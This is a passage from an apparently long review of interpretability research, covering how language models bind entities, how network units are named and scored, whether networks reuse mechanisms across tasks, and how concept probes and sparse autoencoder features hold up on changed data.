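The reflexive mechanism is useful when the question is who loves tea, because tokens in these models receive information only from earlier tokens. "Tim" can't carry information about the "tea" that follows it, so the model has to first determine which name to retrieve and then retrieve it directly.

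When the text contained 20 groups of entities, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined Gemma-2-2B's answers for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from nearby groups. A formula combining all three mechanisms had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's predictions, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, lower than treating every answer as equally likely (0.50). The researchers found similar patterns in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) located order-based and lexical binding in subspaces of the queries and keys that attention compares.

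Two people called Ann in a text are like two identical red cars. The lexical mechanism can't distinguish them because they share a name, and the positional mechanism is unreliable in the middle of a long list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used only distinct entities in each text, so their experiments don't show what models do in this case.

Binding IDs may develop because the training data leave no easier solution. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to match arbitrary tokens in pairs that changed with every example. They then swapped the binding IDs and measured how often the network gave the other answer. It did so 23% of the time with only five different tokens, and nearly always with larger vocabularies. The rate fell from 100% to 44% when each token was always an entity or always an attribute in training.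 A network without attention also reached 100% on the basic task, so attention isn't necessary for binding, at least on such a simple problem.

An individual also has to stay the same individual when its properties change. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models texts in which box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of R and S and a question about what is in R. A model could update its record of both boxes as soon as it processes the instruction, or it could store the original pairs and apply the swap only when it has to answer.

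The evidence favours the second account. The researchers copied activity between runs and found that information about the boxes affected the answer mainly through tokens after the swap, while the model retrieved "sock" from where the word first appeared. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

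One group of these heads seems to point to the right place in the text. Oh and Demberg copied the attention pattern from a second text, in which the answer was in a different place, into the original run. This strongly raised the score of the object in that place in the original text, but had little effect on the score of an object that appeared only in the second text. So the heads carry information about the answer's position rather than its identity. The model seems to work out what box R contains when it needs the answer, rather than maintaining an up-to-date description of the box.

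## Can the codes be given accurate names?

A name for part of a network is a claim about how that part behaves on every input the network could receive, including inputs nobody has examined. A researcher might call the attention heads in the box task "sock heads" because they help the model answer "sock", but they would also help it answer "toy" in the same way.

### How names are produced

Network Dissection names a unit by picking the best match from a fixed list of labels. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended this method by combining labels with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a unit is active only for 50 pictures of lakes and 50 of rivers. "Lake" and "river" can each reach an IoU of only 0.5, but "lake OR river" scores 1. Longer formulas tend to fit better on the pictures used to choose them, because every extra term gives the search another way to correct errors. New pictures are needed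 to check whether the extra terms describe the unit.

A language model can write a description without any list. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 do this for the neurons of GPT-2:

1. Show GPT-4 some passages that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description.
2. Give GPT-4 only the description and some other passages, and ask it to predict the activation at each token. This step is called simulation.
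3. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Anthropic researchers later used a similar score for sparse autoencoder features, including those of Claude 3 Sonnet. Other systems create new inputs to test a description. For example, researchers use an image generator to make pictures that fit the description, then check whether these activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. MAIA, a system from 2024, uses a language model to design and run such experiments.

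### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a unit is active for 100 of 1,000 dog pictures, and those 100 are exactly the huskies. "Dog" is a bad name for the unit, even though it's right every time the unit is active, because anyone who relied on the name would expect the unit to respond to the other 900 dogs.

Two numbers separate these kinds of success. **Precision** is the share of the inputs activating the unit that fit the name. **Recall** is the share of the inputs fitting the name that activate the unit. If 60 of the huskies are standing in snow, three possible names score as follows:

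| Name | Pictures that fit the name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Husky | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Husky in snow | 60 | 60% | 100% | 0.60 |

The pictures that activate the unit most all show huskies, so "dog" and "husky" both fit. If the unit responds most strongly to snowy scenes, "husky in snow" will seem to fit too. As with "basketball" and "orange", a researcher needs pictures that fit some of the names but not others, such as a poodle or a husky on a beach.

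Researchers differ on which number they call precision. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the name as a prediction of the unit's activity, so by their definitions the name "dog" has 100% recall and 10% precision. The definitions above apply throughout this section.

### Which scores can be trusted

Oikarinen and colleagues found that 19 studies had used many different scores for how well a name fits a unit, mostly without saying why. They showed that nearly all of these scores compare how active the unit is for each input with whether (or how well) the name fits that input. This allowed them to test the scores by starting with a name that fits a unit and then damaging the labels that record which inputs the name fits.

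The **missing labels test** deletes half of the labels at random, which makes the name too narrow. The **extra labels test** adds one wrong label for every right one, which makes the name too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. The researchers ran both on real units in image and language models, and on ideal units that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in every version.

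Only 5 of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 combines precision P and recall R, and always ranks names in the same order as IoU:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

Most of the failures happen because most concepts are rare. Suppose that the husky unit is tested on 100,000 pictures, of which 100 show huskies:

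| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Changing the husky labels hardly affects accuracy, because for more than 99,000 of the pictures the unit is inactive and the name doesn't fit.

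Precision alone can't detect a name that is too broad. In the extra labels test, precision didn't drop for any unit. But people who judge only the pictures that activate a unit most are measuring only precision. People judged AlexNet's automatic labels this way in the earlier check, so those labels may describe the strongest responses well and still be too broad.

Tests with generated pictures have the opposite weakness, because they can make a name that is too narrow look perfect. If an image generator draws huskies in snow, all of its pictures will activate the husky unit, so "husky in snow" will seem to be the right name even though the unit responds to huskies anywhere. The ordinary photographs used for comparison also include some huskies, but too few to raise the unit's average activation by much. A common score for these tests is the difference between the unit's average activation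 on the generated pictures and on the ordinary photographs. When half the labels were missing, this score fell for only 60% of real units.

Simulation scores can fail to show that a name is too broad, because of how the inputs are sampled. Predicting the activation for every input takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a sample in which half the inputs strongly activate the unit and the other half are random. Suppose that the 100,000 pictures include 1,000 dogs, and that the sample has 25 pictures that activate the husky unit and 25 random ones. There is an 80% chance that the random half contains no dogs of other breeds, in which case "dog" and "husky" get the same score. On the full set, the correlation is 1 for "husky" and 0.31 for "dog".

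With this kind of sample, correlation fell for only 60% of real units in the extra labels test, compared with 99.9% when all inputs counted equally. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why other researchers found that some of OpenAI's descriptions with very high simulation scores had fairly low F1 scores. The score used for Anthropic's features, a correlation between ranks on the same kind of sample, also failed. Steering the feature provided separate evidence for the name "Golden Gate Bridge", so this failure doesn't make it a bad name. But a name could be too broad and still get a high description score.

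Researchers can correct the sampling by giving more weight to the inputs that the sample under-represents. They can also combine two tests that take little work, using human judgements of the top pictures to estimate precision and generated pictures to estimate recall.

The researchers also compared the scores on units whose correct names are known, such as a classifier's output unit for one class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a name and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. IoU and F1 got 0.81, precision 0.67, and correlation on the half-random samples 0.66. Recall got 0.80 even though it fails the missing labels test, perhaps because few of the wrong names were narrower versions of the right ones. Output units may be easier to name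 than units in the middle of a network.

A reliable score doesn't guarantee a good name. VGG-16's airplane unit had an IoU of 9.0%, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.17. "Airplane" may be the best label on the list for that unit, but it would be a poor guide to where in a picture the unit is active.

### Codes that do not match words

Sometimes no ordinary word covers exactly the same cases as the code. The most systematic evidence comes from comparing learned atoms with HowNet, the database of basic meanings. Hu and colleagues treated each basic meaning as the set of words and phrases that experts had tagged with it, and each atom as the set of entries that activate it. For each meaning, they then searched every layer for the atom whose set matched best, as measured by F1.

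| Model | Average F1 of best single atom | Average F1 of best combination found | Atoms in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.31 | 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.35 | 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.78 | 58 |

Like the husky unit when it is named "dog", the best single atoms had far higher precision than recall, so each typically covered only a small part of the human concept. Most meanings needed more than six atoms, often from different layers, and meanings with more entries tended to need more atoms.

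Good evidence supports the mismatch between single atoms and human concepts. Gemma-2-2B had about 3.8 million atoms across its 26 layers, and even the best match for a concept was usually poor. A smaller dictionary might have less feature splitting and broader atoms, though.

The high scores for combinations are weaker evidence. The search repeatedly added whichever atom most improved F1 on the same entries that determined the final score. An atom that is active for just two entries, both tagged "bacteria", raises recall without lowering precision. With enough such atoms, a combination could score well even if nothing in the network groups bacteria together. The researchers found that combinations spanning more layers didn't score higher, but that doesn't rule out this problem. A better test would choose the atoms using half of the entries and score them on the other half.

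The combination for "morning" in Gemma-2-2B shows both possibilities. Its 40 atoms cover all 113 tagged entries and 20 others. Some of those 20 make sense, such as "get up early" and "matutinal" (an old word for "of the morning"), but others, such as "sunset" and "cryptanalysis", do not.

Single neurons also respond to groups of words that have no common name. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied a language model with the same basic design as GPT-2's smallest version. He placed different common tokens at the same position in a set of texts and measured a neuron's average response to each. He then checked whether the 40 tokens that activated the neuron most had similar vectors in the model's token embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector. On average, only 11 of the 40 formed a group with similar vectors, and the other 29 accounted for 72% of the neuron's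 response.

Oskin says this larger part has no name in the vocabulary. But the measure can miss groups that people would recognise. Token embeddings mostly place words close together if one can replace the other, as "street" can replace "road". Streets, rooms and beds can all have corners, but the words aren't interchangeable, so their embeddings may not be close.

Many of the unnamed tokens belong to grammatical categories. Oskin sorted each neuron's tokens by how far the signal behind them had travelled through the network, and the groups were more grammatically uniform than random ones. One group includes "can", "may", "could" and "should", but also "make" and "using". "Verbs like *can* and *should*" describes most of that group reasonably well, even though no single token means that. So a code that has no word for it may still have an accurate description, though a longer and less tidy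 one.

### New words

If a code is useful but takes a whole paragraph to describe, people could coin a new word, or neologism, for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They assume that people and machines have different concepts, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. A good neologism should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to be informative.

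One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word. In one demonstration, the new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and in another it made them more varied.

This gives people a word that works on the model, but they may not know exactly what it means. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a follow-up paper from later in 2025, asked models to describe their new words. To test a description, the researchers put it in a prompt in place of the word and checked whether it had the same effect. Some descriptions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, which look unrelated to people but change the model's answers in a similar way. A description can therefore pass the test even if a person would misunderstand it.

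A new word also might not name anything the model was already using. The word's vector is trained only to produce the desired answers, so it may combine several existing codes or cause behaviour the model never showed before. To claim that the word names an existing code, a researcher would have to find that code in the model's activity on ordinary text that doesn't contain the word.

### When a name can be relied on

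A name should predict when the code is active on inputs that weren't used to choose the name, ideally inputs from a different source. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which neurons seemed to have clear meanings in one collection of text and different ones in another. That study looked only at the neurons' strongest responses, so the names may have been wrong even for the first collection.

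The name should also fit inputs beyond the top few. Oskin tried to predict from each neuron's weights which of 512 common tokens would activate it most. For the top 8 tokens, the predicted and measured lists overlapped by 59%, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect match. By the top 256, the overlap was below chance. A name based on the top of such a list would describe the neuron's strongest responses but little of the rest.

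Predictions about a model's codes can be accurate even when the model is poor. Three of the eight copies that Oskin trained with different random seeds were clearly worse at predicting text. On a related measure, the top 8 tokens were easier to predict from the weights in these failed copies (41% to 49%) than in the successful ones (34% to 38%). A network with less varied activity may be easier to describe. Comparisons of how well people can name the codes in two models should therefore also report how well the models perform.

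A name is useful for steering only if it also lets researchers predict what happens when they change the code. This may require a second name, because what activates a unit can differ from what the unit does. Suppose a neuron is active after the word "Golden" and makes "Gate" more likely to come next. "Golden" describes the neuron's input and "Gate" describes its output, so "Golden" is still an accurate name for the input if a researcher amplifies the neuron and the model writes "Gate".

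Oskin names a component's output by collecting the tokens that the component helps the model predict. Across 1.5 million predictions, this method named nearly half of the model's 46,080 components, which included neurons and individual channels of attention heads. Most of the names are categories, such as first names or units of measurement. Each name also comes with the component's share of the push towards a prediction, such as a seventh for "dogs".

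Removing components tested those numbers. Removing components credited with less than 5% of the push towards a token lowered the token's score by about a third of a point, while removing those credited with more than 15% lowered it by over two points. The credited share and the drop in score had a correlation of 0.60, so the names predict the effect of removal fairly well but leave much of it unexplained.

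Amplifying components gave a clearer result. When Oskin multiplied a component's activation by four, the tokens that its output weights favour rose by 0.89 points, compared with 0.05 for tokens favoured by other components. The component's own tokens rose more in 97% of cases. Part of this effect is expected, because amplifying a component adds more of its output vector to the activity. Later layers could have cancelled or redirected the change, but the effect appeared even when the amplified component was in the first layer.

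The sign of the activation matters too, because an attention channel can be positive in one context and negative in another, and a negative value suppresses the tokens that a positive one promotes. Amplifying a channel moved the expected tokens in 88% to 91% of cases when Oskin took the sign into account, but in only 47% to 49%, no better than chance, when he ignored it.

How much testing a name needs depends on its use. Someone who wants to detect huskies needs a name that predicts the unit's activity on new pictures, and may not care how the unit affects the output. Someone who wants to make a model write about huskies needs a name that predicts the effect of amplifying the unit. A researcher who claims that the network itself uses the unit as its concept of a husky needs a name that predicts both.

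## Do networks reuse the same mechanism in different tasks?

A component can have an accurate name and still be used in only one task. Suppose a network adds up prices in one task and travel times in another. It might use the same weights for both sums, or training might have produced two separate adders. If it uses the same weights, whatever a researcher learns about them by studying the price task also applies to travel times.

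To show that a network reuses a mechanism, a researcher has to find a component that carries out the same step in two tasks, and then show that damaging it harms both. Harm to both tasks is weak evidence by itself, because removing the units that detect digits would disrupt two addition tasks even if the network used a separate mechanism to add in each.

The opposite pattern is a **double dissociation**, in which damage to one part of the brain harms task A but not task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. Neuroscientists treat this as evidence that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. Half of the pattern isn't enough, because if damage harms only the adding of prices, that task may just be more fragile.

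### Parts that can fail separately

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociations in recurrent networks with 256 units that had each learned 11 simple tasks. In one task, the network outputs the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, it receives two stimuli and outputs the direction of the stronger one. These two tasks share no computation.

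The researchers divided the activity into one part for each of the two tasks and a remainder. They did this at three levels:

- **Unit**: each part is a set of units.
- **Orthogonal**: the researchers rotate the axes first, so each part is a subspace that can involve every unit.
- **Linear**: they can also stretch and skew the axes, so the subspaces need not be at right angles.

They then set one part to zero at every time step and measured accuracy on new trials. Their index of double dissociation is

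$$\text{index} = \min(\text{own}_A,\ \text{own}_B) - \max(\text{other}_A,\ \text{other}_B)$$

where own_A is the accuracy lost on task A when they remove A's part, and other_A is the accuracy lost on A when they remove B's part. A negative result counts as 0.

A smaller experiment shows how the index works. A network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which one to report. The table gives averages over ten networks at the linear level.

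| Part removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Removing a task's own part lowers accuracy on that task by at least 31.4 points, and removing the other task's part lowers it by at most 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. Guessing is right half the time, so the index would be about 0.37 if removing each part reduced the network to guessing on that part's task and left the other task unaffected.

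For the opposite-direction and stronger-stimulus tasks, the result depended on whether each unit applied the softplus or the tanh function to its input. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

| Network | Unit | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

A network can separate two tasks along directions that don't line up with individual units, just as it can with concepts. Someone who removed only units from the tanh networks would therefore wrongly conclude that the two tasks are inseparable.

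A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested for this in the motion and colour networks. Maps trained on the real answers scored 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and an average of 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching. When the researchers removed the single directions that best predicted the motion and colour evidence, accuracy changed by less than half a point, so the networks must rely on more than those directions.

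The paper also reports that image models separate content from style, and language models separate grammar from meaning, but the evidence for this is weaker. The abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments measured retrieval. For example, the researchers repainted photographs in the styles of various paintings and checked whether a picture's nearest neighbours in the "style" subspace shared its style. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, a picture had 16 times as many neighbours of its own style in the style subspace as in the content subspace. When they could only sort units into two groups, the ratio was 1.1. This shows that the information is separable, but not that removing the content subspace would stop the model from recognising objects while leaving its judgements of style intact. Saha and colleagues list testing this as a next step.

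The clear double dissociation also isn't evidence of reuse, because the two tasks involved had no step in common. A better test of reuse is a pair of tasks that share a step, such as choosing the stronger of two stimuli with and without a delay between them. For this pair, the highest index for any linear map was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0 in tanh networks. A shared comparison step would produce this result, but so would a failure to find the part of the network used for either task, because the index is also 0 when neither removal does much damage.

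The remainder in the motion and colour networks is a more direct candidate for a shared mechanism, because removing it lowered performance by about 15 points on both tasks. But nobody has identified what it computes, so it meets only the damage condition.

### Attention heads that serve two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares how GPT2-Medium performs two tasks that look quite different. In the name task, a text mentions Matthew and Robert and breaks off before saying whom Robert gave a ring to, and the model should continue with "Matthew". In the colour task, a text lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the pencil's colour.

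To find the attention heads that matter, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output for a different text and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. They then worked backwards to the heads that influence those heads. The two circuits had similar steps:

| Step | Name task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" | "pencil" |
| Guide the next step | Inhibition heads direct attention away from "Robert" | Content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
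| Copy a word | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

The two circuits shared 25 heads. Four more were only in the name circuit and three only in the colour circuit, so the overlap was 25 out of 32, or 78%. GPT2-Medium has 384 heads, and two random sets of 29 and 28 would share about two. Some of the shared heads might be important in every task, but this can't explain all of the overlap, because a circuit that other researchers found in a smaller GPT-2 model, for choosing a year later than a given one, shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in that model.

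GPT2-Medium was right only 49.6% of the time on the colour task, where guessing among the three colours would give 33%. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. When researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads responded as expected from the name circuit. The mover heads can therefore use the inhibition signal in either task. But researchers had to intervene to make this happen in the colour task, as they did with the grafted states in the ABCD experiment.

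Both tasks involve finding a repeated word and copying another word from the text, so the shared heads may be specific to copying. A 2024 study by Nainani and others found that GPT-2 also reuses the name circuit, with some extra connections, when the wording of the prompt changes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a related difficulty in its own experiments. Heads chosen on symbolic prompts also had an effect on prompts in ordinary language, but the answer was "yes" or "no" in both, so the heads might combine evidence in both tasks or only help to produce the answer.

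### Vectors that start a task

A language model can often work out a task from a few examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it continues with "slow". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry information about which task the examples show. They extracted it in three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
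2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer reveal the task. Insert one head's average output and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Pick the heads that help most across many tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is the task's **function vector**.

The researchers then added the vector to the activity for a prompt that contained a new word but no examples. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translation.

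| Model | Word alone | With function vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The tests included only words that the model got right when it had ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word usually brings to mind, it gave the opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

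The rest of the network performs the task when a function vector is added. The same vector has to work for turning "fast" into "slow" and "hot" into "cold", so the rest of the network must find each opposite. Consistent with this, the vector had much less effect when the researchers added it in late layers, where little computation remains. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) therefore distinguishes a fixed direction for a task from an operation whose effect depends on the input, and argues that function vectors alone don't establish such an operation.

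*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) supports this reading with tests on 12 tasks and six models. The better a model could already do a task without examples, the better function vectors worked on it, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. So the vectors redirect the model's existing abilities rather than adding new ones.

The vectors also depend on the format of the prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when taken from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Other heads had more stable codes across formats, but they were not the heads that affected the answers most. Todd and colleagues had reported that GPT-J's vectors still worked with 20 new templates, at 40.0% accuracy without examples, but those templates changed only the text around and between the examples, a smaller change than switching to multiple choice.

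Function vectors are good evidence that a model can start the same procedure in many contexts, and that some of the same attention heads select the procedure in different tasks. They don't show whether two procedures share any steps after they start.

### Learning the same sum twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) built a task in which reuse would be the obvious solution. A network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and must output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two sums have separate input and output units, but the operation is the same.

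To find the weights behind each sum, the researchers used **weight masks**:

1. Train the network on both sums, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a switch that either keeps or removes it.
3. Train only the switches, using examples of a + b, with a penalty for keeping weights. The weights that remain are the ones needed for a + b.
4. Invert the mask, so that it removes those weights and keeps all the others, and test both sums.

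If the network had one adder, removing the weights for a + b would also ruin c + d. The table shows the results for an ordinary feedforward network and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

| Weights removed | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Needed for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Needed for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

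This is a double dissociation, so the networks had learned addition twice, once for each task. It counts against reuse because both tasks require addition.

The networks had enough room for two adders, and nothing in their training rewarded sharing. Csordás and colleagues made reuse easier in another experiment, in which a network learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. A new first layer could undo the scrambling, so the rest of the network didn't need to change. The researchers let the network relearn its first layer freely, but later layers still shared few weights between tasks until unused weights ran out. The later layers did share when the researchers biased the masks towards weights already in use, which showed that sharing was possible.

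Csordás and colleagues think routing is the obstacle to reuse. To use one adder for both sums, a network must bring each pair of numbers to it in the same format and send each result to the right output. An ordinary network has to do this with the same kind of weights that transform the data, which seems hard to learn. When they trained a network to add and multiply using the same input and output units, it shared more weights between the two operations in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. Sharing seemed to depend more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were.

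GPT2-Medium shares heads between tasks, possibly because all its tasks use the same words as inputs and outputs, and because attention can bring information from different places in a text to the same head. The small networks that learned two sums had neither advantage.

But transformers also failed one of the tests. Csordás and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM to translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves, then fitted masks on a subset of the commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared with "twice" and similar words. The weights that the masks kept did much worse on the missing combinations. Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks had learned separate patterns and not a general rule. The result is also compatible with a shared rule for "twice", if the mask removed only the weights that connect "jump" to it.

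### Good predictions without a reusable law

A network that predicts planetary orbits almost perfectly might seem to need a law of gravity. But there are at least two ways to predict a planet's next position. One follows Newton, starting from the last two positions:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,r_t}{|r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Here r_t is the planet's position relative to its sun, M is the sun's mass, G is the gravitational constant and Δt is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. The other method follows Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. It fits an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continues along it. Both methods can predict orbits well, but only Newton's computes a force that you could reuse for a spacecraft with its engine running.

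In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's law. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of new orbits had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. If it had learned the law, those examples should have been enough.

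Its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best related the predicted forces to the true masses and distances. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different nonsensical formulas, three of which didn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

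The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does. The transformer therefore had little information about the planet's mass, which the formula requires, while the comparison model received it directly. But this doesn't explain the whole failure, because the positions in the input determine the distance, and a model using Newton's law should at least have got the effect of distance right.

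In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found another problem with the original set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from those vectors with an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise to calculate distances well.

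Liu and colleagues instead gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many earlier positions they could use. Linear probes then looked for the force and for the shape of the ellipse:

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for shape of ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with more positions predicted orbits better, probably because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. Choosing the network that predicts best would therefore favour the one that encodes force less precisely. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so it's unclear whether the two-position network uses its force code or could apply it to a new task.

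Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on lists of Othello moves. They trained these networks further on small sets of games in which every board position had a random label of 0 or 1. Two games can reach the same board through different moves, so a network that uses its knowledge of the board should give both the same label. A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.703 out of 1 on this test, and one with no Othello training scored 0.708. The Othello-trained transformer was also worse at giving different boards different labels (0.624 against 0.843). In four other types of network, Othello training improved the first score but lowered the second.

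The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. That is enough to predict legal moves, but new tasks, such as judging whether black or white has more pieces, can depend on the rest of the board. The networks that were better at telling boards apart also learned those tasks better.

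## Can identified concepts carry knowledge to new situations?

The Othello and orbit networks did badly when they had to apply what they had learned to a new question. A person who has found a concept code in a network may be able to carry the knowledge over instead. There are four ways to use the code:

- **Reading**: measure the code on new inputs to detect the concept there.
- **Predicting**: make a model reach its answer through a short list of named concepts, so that people can check and correct them.
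- **Editing**: add the concept to the activity or remove it, to change what a model does or learns.
- **Teaching**: use the concept to choose examples from which another model or a person can learn.

All four depend on the code meaning the same thing in the new situation as in the old. The airplane unit in VGG-16 was still informative on unfamiliar photographs from ImageNet. Cases are harder when things that used to occur together start to occur separately.

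### A "boat" direction that has absorbed "water"

Suppose a boat adds (1, 0) to a layer's activity and water adds (0, 2). A researcher collects 100 pictures with boats, 90 of which show water, and 100 pictures without boats, 10 of which show water. The average vectors are (1, 1.8) and (0, 0.2), so the difference of means is (1, 1.6).

| Picture | Activation vector | Read with (1, 1.6) | Read with (1, 0) |
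|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | (1, 2) | 4.2 | 1 |
| Boat on a trailer | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Empty lake | (0, 2) | 3.2 | 0 |
| Car park | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

On the researcher's own pictures, the direction (1, 1.6) looks excellent, with an AUROC of 0.99. In a collection where all four kinds of picture are equally common, the AUROC falls to 0.75. If the task is to tell boats on trailers from empty lakes, the AUROC is 0, because every empty lake scores higher than every boat on a trailer.

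Steering has the same fault. Adding (1, 1.6) to the activity for a car park adds one boat and 0.8 of the usual amount of water.

Comparing pictures that differ only in whether they contain a boat solves this problem. Subtracting the vector for empty lakes from the vector for boats on water gives (1, 0), and so does subtracting the vector for car parks from the vector for boats on trailers. A probe could also learn this direction from the 20 exceptional pictures. But if every boat had been on water and no other picture had shown water, no method could have distinguished "boat" from "water".

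Researchers can balance the pictures only for things they have thought of. Nolting and colleagues discovered the gorilla probe's reliance on nursing infants only when they checked which parts of the pictures influenced it.

### Reading a concept in changed data

Sparse autoencoder features might be less prone to this problem, because each is meant to stand for one concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. It compared a plain probe, a logistic regression on Gemma-2-9B's activation vector at the last token, with an autoencoder probe, which used only the features whose activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

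In ordinary conditions, the autoencoder probes beat the best plain method on only 2.2% of the tasks. The researchers then changed the test data for eight tasks, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The plain probe generally performed better on the changed data too.

In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all. "The English phrase *living room*" would have been a more accurate description, but testing on English text alone couldn't have shown that the original was too broad.

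Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant features caused the drop in performance. They had another language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the top one. This raised the AUROC on changed data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment, far less than the probes had lost. The relevant features themselves were too narrow. Feature splitting could explain this, if the autoencoder gave each language its own feature for a concept that the network represents similarly in both.

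Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, then tested them on both familiar and new kinds of request. Plain linear probes were almost perfect on both. Probes on about 20 autoencoder features did well on the familiar kinds but distinctly worse on the new ones. A plain probe also did worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activity, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some relevant information.

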